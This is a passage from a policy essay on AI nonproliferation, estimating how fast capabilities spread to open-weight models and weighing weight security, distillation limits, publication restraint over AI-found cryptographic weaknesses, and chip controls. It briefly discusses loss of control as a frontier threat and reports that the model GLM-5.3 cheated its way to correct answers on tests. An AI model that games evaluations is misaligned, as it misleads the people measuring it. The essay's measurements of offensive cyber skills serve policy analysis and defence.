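The disagreement about r matters less for the legal threshold than for a small group training its own model. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold of this kind becomes ineffective in about two years. The time until a small group could train its own model ranges from under two years to almost seven. The figures for the small group are also the least reliable, because they assume that r stays constant while the requirement falls two-thousandfold. Toner's "couple of years" fits the faster rates, but she is describing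 when a model can run on a small machine, which may happen well before anyone can train one there.

A threshold fixed in FLOP does not follow the frontier either. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so the largest runs increase tenfold in about seventeen months, and a threshold that once covered only the leaders soon covers many ordinary models. Legislators would have to divide the threshold by r every year to keep covering a fixed capability, or multiply it by about five to cover only the frontier. One threshold cannot do both, so anyone who demands a compute threshold should specify which of the two it is for and who will update it.

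### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

All the estimates of r above use models from before 2026, and evidence suggests that frontier progress has since sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He proposed it as a shared measure for developers' safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

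*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

This does not mean that r is seven times higher. Researchers measure r by holding a capability fixed and finding how little compute can reach it. The loss record tracks successive models from one leading company, OpenAI, regardless of how much compute each used. Loss can fall because OpenAI found better methods or because it trained a bigger model, and training a bigger model does not by itself reduce the compute needed to reach old capabilities.

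In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that both happened at once. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused computing power within a few months. This is partly guesswork, but if it is right, some of the acceleration is a one-off.

Loss is also a poor measure of gains from post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

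Open-weight models show something similar. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models predict text equally well. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed all of that improvement.

The acceleration is still a reason to take the higher estimates of r seriously, though r can't be calculated from the loss record. If better methods caused much of the acceleration, other developers will eventually learn or rediscover them, and existing capabilities will become cheaper faster than the data up to 2025 suggest.

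### Which worries concern which target

Misuse by small groups depends on a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs a model good enough for the job, whether or not better ones exist. Toner considers export controls on chips useless for stopping people from stacking eight of them in a basement. She would instead use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences.

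Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them, is mainly a frontier problem. The systems most likely to be beyond human control will appear first at the few companies that spend the most on compute, and a government can supervise those companies. But if systems become uncontrollable at some level of capability, the access effect applies to that level too. Supervising the frontier then delays the danger, and the outcome depends on whether anyone learns to control such systems in the meantime.

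To the extent that states want to be ahead of each other, they are competing over the most advanced systems. Chip controls are more promising here because, as Toner notes, the clusters that train frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. But a state that only needs a model good enough for a particular military task is pursuing a fixed capability, and keeping that state a year behind the frontier may not prevent much.

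Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists and hackers, though they worry at least as much about AI takeover and expect restrictions to last only a short time. Their audience hears a demand for permanent control over a fixed capability, which is the version least likely to work. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly make that demand, proposing to track chips to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Toner is pessimistic about using the controls they want built into chips for this purpose, but she thinks the same controls might, with much more technical work, help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI.

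## Estimating how many months pass before a capability is freely available

Catch-up progress indicates how soon a follower could afford to train a model with a given capability. Most users never have to train one, because some company usually publishes the weights of a comparable model first. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different tests, different definitions of a match, and different start and end dates.

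### Starting and stopping the clock

A simple way to measure the lag is to set score thresholds on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, at intervals of, say, 5 per cent. For each threshold, researchers find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The time between the two release dates is one measurement of the lag.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 passed several of the same benchmark thresholds as o1-preview, which gives a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, for each of them.

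A 2026 analysis applied this method to 17 benchmarks and collected about 110 measurements. Real data has more gaps than the example suggests, because few benchmarks test every model. If testers skipped the first open-weight model capable of reaching a given score, the measured lag is too long. The analysts excluded cases where they thought a missing model would have changed the lag substantially, so their results depend partly on judgement.

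In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate a longer lag between o1-preview and R1. They averaged the benchmarks that mattered most at the time, and R1 started 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months. Both estimates are defensible, since R1 matched o1-preview on some tests in January but didn't catch up on the average until May.

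The 4.3-month lag can also be dated in two ways. A forward-looking lag is dated to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and measures how long a new closed model's abilities stay exclusive. A backward-looking lag is dated to January 2025 and measures how far back one must go to find a closed model as good as the best open-weight one. Anyone who wants to restrict a new model needs the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until an open-weight model has caught up. An average of only the capabilities that open-weight models have already matched would leave out those taking longest to spread.

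Published figures therefore mostly measure past lags. A four-month lag measured in May is the time followers took to match capabilities that first appeared in January. It will hold for capabilities that first appear in May only if followers keep catching up at the same speed.

### General capability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores since January 2023 and measured how much later open-weight models reached the same scores. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline figure is rounded to 3 months. Open-weight models were about 7 points behind on the index.

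The lag has varied widely around this average. GPT-4 stayed ahead of every open-weight model for about 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2. But in mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap reopened only when OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day in the period, the researchers took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favours the open-weight model, which only has to score higher in 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

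Using the most recent such date also starts the count too late. Suppose a closed model reaches some score in January, a much better closed model replaces it in April, and an open-weight model reaches the January score in June. The capability took five months to become freely available, but Epoch's rule gives two, because it counts from April, when closed models passed that score. Five months is the right figure for estimating how long a restriction on the January model could have lasted.

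*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a closed model reached the open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A lag measured on release day will therefore be shorter than the average over the whole period.

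Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since 23 October. Measured to that date, the lag would be 52 days. The November date is the right one for nonproliferation, because until then Moonshot could still cut off a customer or change the safeguards.

Other major open-weight models were behind by between 71 days (Llama 3.1-405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo, the best American one) on the day their weights came out. R1 was 130 days behind, the same as under the threshold method.

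Even the order of the closed models depends on the index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in joint first place on Epoch's index, ahead of Fable 5.1. Willison reports that those two models tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in second with 55.

### Cyberattack skills

A general index is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill, so a demand aimed at a fixed capability should rely on the lag measured for that capability. Finding and exploiting software flaws is the best-studied case. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

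AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking into a website. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded person with little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten or more years' experience. AISI also tested models on simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack by themselves. In one of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

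Comparing two of these models shows that the lag depends on the task. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 131 days later. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore a little over four months for single tasks and almost seven for a long attack.

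AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that any of the models could carry out such an attack on a well-protected company.

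By the time these skills became freely available, they had also become cheaper to use. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A full-length run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks after five months, cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

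The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months. CAISI used a statistical method from educational testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

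p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. This puts models on one scale even if they took somewhat different tests.

Other measurements of cyber skills fall in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to measure how long a task, in human working time, each model could handle. Open-weight models trailed the best models by about 5.7 months. The task length the best models could handle had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

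In the same study, raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased the length of tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the study's rate. If open-weight models gained as much from a bigger budget, an attacker could make up for the whole lag by spending more. But GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 in runs of up to 100 million tokens, which suggests that a bigger budget isn't always enough.

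In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026. The best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI had warned that its July figure might not hold for the next generation, because two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps. Partial evidence came in September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete software exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced this ability with Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and "strong" does not mean that the two models scored the same. Still, the large jump did not noticeably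 lengthen the period in which only closed models had this kind of ability.

### What makes the measured lag too short or too long

Leaked test questions and tuning to benchmarks distort the measured lag as well as estimates of catch-up progress. They seem to raise open-weight models' scores more than closed models' scores. In the 17-benchmark analysis, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

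CAISI found the same pattern within a single model. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Z.ai had described its model as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below Opus 4.6.

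Private tests can make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese model through another hosting company rather than the developer's own service, and the score drops if that company has set the model up badly. CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2's weights, running them on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce two of the scores Z.ai had published. Small details of the set-up can also matter. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

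Some tests counted as private are not completely private either, and the known leaks mostly favour closed models. For example, OpenAI had access to part of a well-known private mathematics benchmark. The estimate of 8 to 10 months may therefore be somewhat too long, though I would be surprised if hosting and leaks explained the whole difference between it and the estimate from public tests.

Models can also cheat on tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests by the security firm Irregular. If testers miss the cheating, they overrate the model. Closed models may cheat too, so missed cheating could make the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

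Benchmarks also don't capture everything that makes a model useful. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 could outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

All these studies measure the lag from the day the public can use a closed model, but its developer has it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Adding a delay that long to a four-month lag nearly doubles the time from when a capability first exists to when anyone can download it. Outsiders benefit from the extra months only if the developer tells them what is coming or gives them early access.

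### Whether the gap is closing

| Source | Date or period | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Public and private tests | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
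| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder | 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

AISI's two figures show the gap narrowing. Cloutier and colleagues go further and argue that the time to catch up halves with each era of AI. They measured how long open-weight models took to match a leading closed model from the start of each era. In the reasoning era, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. But a drop from 8.5 to 6 months is not a halving, and three eras are too few to establish a rule.

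In the 17-benchmark analysis, by contrast, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since on both public and private tests. Epoch's general estimate also rose, from three months to four, but four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates.

The starting point explains some of this. R1 marked an unusually good moment for open-weight models, so a series that begins with it is likely to show them slipping back. The studies also test different skills. The evidence does not support planning on a steady trend in either direction. For example, Dborin's *Prediction* used a look-back method like Raschka's to predict a frontier open-weight release for 3 December 2026, but on that day the best open-weight model was three months behind.

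The low end of the range, two to four months, is the better estimate for planning against misuse, because an attacker needs only one open-weight model that is good enough at one task. The private tests and simulated attacks, which suggest seven months or more, are a better guide to when open-weight models can replace closed ones in long, unfamiliar work.

### From a download to a home computer

Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, the combined memory of nearly fifty high-end gaming cards. It would fit on one server with eight of the newest data-centre chips, which a company can buy and many more people can rent.

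Smaller models take longer to reach the same level. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the group's research, includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The year is counted from the closed model's release, so it includes the months before the first open-weight model of any size matches it.

Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 suggest that this still held. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card. The model scored 144.9 on the general index, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and below OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so it was ten to twelve months behind. The margin of error is wide, from 141 to 151, and small models' scores may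 depend even more on familiar test questions.

For most of a year after an open model matches a capability, then, people who want to run a model with that capability themselves must own or rent a server. After that, a gaming computer may be enough.

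## Demands to slow copying: secure weights, limits on distillation and restraint in publishing

A developer can catch up with a closed model without repeating all the work by stealing its weights, training on its answers, or learning the methods from papers and former employees. The corresponding demands are to guard the weights, stop rivals from training on the answers, and publish less. None of these measures prevents a developer from releasing its own weights, so they can keep a capability closed only until some open-weight model matches it, which has recently taken a few months.

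### Guarding the weights

People who work on weight security usually refer to the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND. Each level is the protection a developer needs against a certain class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
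| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The report describes 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of detailed requirements, defines SL5, the top level, only as security that could "plausibly thwart" such operations.

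The leading labs do not publish the security level they currently meet, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not name a level. US intelligence officials fear that China could steal some of the labs' work, and the labs are responsible for their own security, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). A demand for SL3 or SL4 would have to include outside audits, because at present only the lab knows whether it complies.

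Securing model weights is the demand on AI most like guarding fissile material. Few organizations hold the weights, they know where the weights are, and a thief gets something that would be very hard to produce independently. The weights are also large enough that limiting outgoing traffic can slow theft. If the developer capped traffic from the machines holding a two-terabyte model at one megabit a second, copying it would take six months instead of a few hours. Answers to customers are mostly text and need far less capacity than copying the weights quickly would.

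The comparison between model weights and plutonium fails once either has been stolen. Police can end the danger by recovering the plutonium, but a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

Good security can probably prevent theft by criminals and terrorists. It may only delay a leading state, and Hendrycks and his co-authors thought even that implausible. Security also stops protecting a capability once a comparable open-weight model appears. If that takes four months, security that would have held for four years protects the capability for only four months. Developers still need security, because they always have a newer model to protect and a thief with the weights can ignore every safeguard on the developer's service.

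### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions or tasks and uses them as training text for its own model, known as the student. The student learns more per word from these answers than from most web pages because they contain worked solutions to the tasks the developer cares about. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distils them without permission.

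The most detailed public accusation of distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

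Anthropic concluded that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so it does not show that export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many observers were unsympathetic, partly because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over the books it used for training. The counts may well be accurate, but they don't show how much the student models learned.

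Anson Ho tries to estimate this in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Ho starts by noting that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is a lot given that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model.

If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, its share would be little more than one billion tokens. By Anthropic's figures, Claude probably contributed little to DeepSeek's models, unless Anthropic missed some of DeepSeek's traffic.

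Small models distilled from R1 kept more of its ability in mathematics than in science. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 97.3 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8 per cent respectively. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but does not remove it, and that it saves much more compute for someone who wants only a narrow skill. That would make nonproliferation harder, because the skills that worry people most, such as finding software flaws, are fairly narrow.

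Others think the labs exaggerate the role of distillation. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses a Z.ai model that came close to the best public American models on coding benchmarks. Z.ai kept the pretrained model from GLM-5.2 and extended the reinforcement learning that follows, using more tasks, more varied practice environments and more compute. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, and Lambert argues that a company can't get the environments or infrastructure for it by copying answers.

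Lambert gives several other explanations. Z.ai has skilled staff and has worked on the same line of models for years. It probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Chinese labs have also been buying training environments from American data companies, possibly the same ones that American labs use.

Distillation and reinforcement learning overlap more than Lambert suggests. Anthropic says distillers also use its models to generate practice tasks and grade the student model's attempts, both of which feed into reinforcement learning. But Z.ai was not among the companies Anthropic accused, and Ho likewise thinks followers need to do much of this training themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if copying had replaced research. Distillation seems to substantially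 help followers that are already competent, but it probably doesn't explain how they became competent.

Anthropic has since made copying harder. Its models produce a record of their reasoning before they answer, and the company encrypts this record before sending it to business customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes new checks on how customers can send these records back in later requests. The checks apply to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, they apply only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On most of these models, only the account that produced a record, or one linked to it, can now use it. The checks also affect legitimate customers. Software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation may need changes, and a stopgap from Anthropic can make requests noticeably more expensive.

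Measures like these delay followers, though partial enforcement may not achieve much. If Anthropic had blocked nine-tenths of MiniMax's traffic, about 10 billion tokens would still have got through, more than twice what it takes to distil R1. A developer could nearly stop distillation by offering its best model only to vetted customers, but it would lose most of its market, and many people with good uses for the model would go without. A realistic demand is for developers to verify large customers and share warnings about suspicious accounts, in the hope of adding some weeks or months to the lag.

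### Publishing methods or keeping them secret

A published paper can save a competitor months of failed experiments, and a released model gives it something to study and build on. Willison (2025) quotes an observation that some Chinese companies began serious work on large models only after DeepSeek's success and needed about six months to roughly match the best open models. The richest labs also read academic papers and can study open-weight models. A lab that stops publishing slows its followers, but if every lab stopped, the leaders would lose a source of knowledge too.

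Even without a paper, a new product shows competitors that something is possible. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched after the first had run it. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, yet several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Cloutier and colleagues say that in each era of language models, rivals identify the leader's main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

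Ho points out that even a rival company that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and that it usually has to find out which details matter first. Secrecy can make finding those details take longer.

Keeping a method secret is harder than guarding weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, its term for techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. An insight may be spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Sometimes a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass it on, and a cap on outgoing data can't prevent that.

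Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 kinds of attack and again define five levels of protection. The main principle is compartmentalisation, meaning few people know the whole of any important idea. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The third adds formal classification and controls on insiders. The top two might require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures could take years and government help to put in place.

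A lab under those rules would resemble a nuclear weapons laboratory, and its own research would probably slow down. The demand makes more sense for a few methods that would give a follower a large jump than for research in general. Even then, it would probably delay competitors by months, because they can see what the finished product does and work backwards.

### The dispute over AI-found weaknesses in encryption

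Encryption became the main test of publication restraint in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking agency, that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. The labs had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

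The US government asked three companies, including Anthropic and Google, to pause AI-powered cryptography work, and all three agreed, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic has been holding back since October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. The NSA is also considering tighter rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first.

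This dispute combines a demand to keep dangerous findings secret with a demand to stop looking for them.

Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the demand for secure weights. On publishing, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks in July 2026 on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a standard cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. When later discoveries concerned cryptography that protects the internet today, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

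On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that uses different mathematics and does not have these weaknesses. This showed defenders what to do without giving attackers instructions. Rivals did learn from the warning that there was something to find, but few organisations would replace their encryption without a reason.

How much the secrecy helps depends on how long the replacement takes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the warning. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyberattack skills by six to seven months. Nobody has measured the lag for cryptography, but if it is similar, the best-prepared companies will finish at about the time others can repeat the discovery, and slower organisations will still be exposed.

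For ordinary software flaws, the period can be much shorter, because publishing a fix reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

The demand to stop the research is much more contentious. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company selling encryption products, responded to the government's warning two days later. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that people trust a cipher because experts have spent years failing to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument approvingly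 in a joint statement the next day, although both had reportedly paused such research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

One argument for a pause is that a spy can't steal a discovery nobody has made, so a lab unsure of its security might reasonably wait. But one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same lead applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

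A Chinese lab that is 90 days behind on general ability may take longer than 90 days to find the same weaknesses, since it would also have to spend compute looking for them. Still, Goldwasser and Soghoian are probably right about a long pause by American labs alone, which would leave defenders knowing less about which systems are weak and do nothing to stop anyone abroad. A short pause to secure existing findings and prepare a warning is easier to justify.

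The labs' statement contains another reason to doubt that one company's silence would be enough. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, so each company would have made its discovery even if the other had kept quiet or never looked.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, or how much time separated their discoveries. Both also have frontier models, so their experience is weak evidence about what a lab several months behind could find on its own. Withholding a discovery probably does little to slow a rival with an equally good model, but it can delay people who have only weaker models until those models improve enough to find it too.

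## Demands on computer chips: what they can hold back and for how long

Advanced chips are AI's closest thing to a chokepoint, because very few companies can make them. A government can block their export, require owners to report how they use them, check where they are, or limit how many can work together. All four demands restrict the training of new models more effectively than the use of finished ones.

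### From ASML's machines to a data centre

Several steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one or a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs the most widely used ones. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. US export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the US government can restrict sales by foreign companies.

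Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites expert estimates that the number could rise to millions by 2030. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Epoch AI reports that the biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes, and that a site of that size takes about two years to build.

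Outsiders can follow data centre construction in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged that a building was running when its cooling fans left coloured smears in the images, a sign that the fans were moving. The site now has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts and has cost about $6.4 billion. These figures are estimates, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside or what they are computing.

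### A cluster of 100,000 chips and a room of eight

The table compares two groups of H100s. As in the earlier training example, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and the model has one trillion weights and took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| | 100,000 chips | Eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power, before cooling | About 125 megawatts | About 10 kilowatts |
| How outsiders could find it | Satellite images, power connections, sales records | Sales records or a tip-off |
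| Time to train the model | 5 weeks | Nearly 1,200 years |
| Most training possible in six months | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Copies of the model running at 50 tokens a second | Up to 400,000 | Up to about 30 |

The eight chips fit in one server that draws about as much power as an electric shower. They could run a frontier model, but they could not train one in any useful time. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, so they fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s.

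Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a task of one million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a sixty-millionth of what it took to train the model. The eight chips could do at most 140 such tasks a day if the model uses all its weights for each token, and fewer in practice because moving data in and out of memory also takes time. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token and so run faster.

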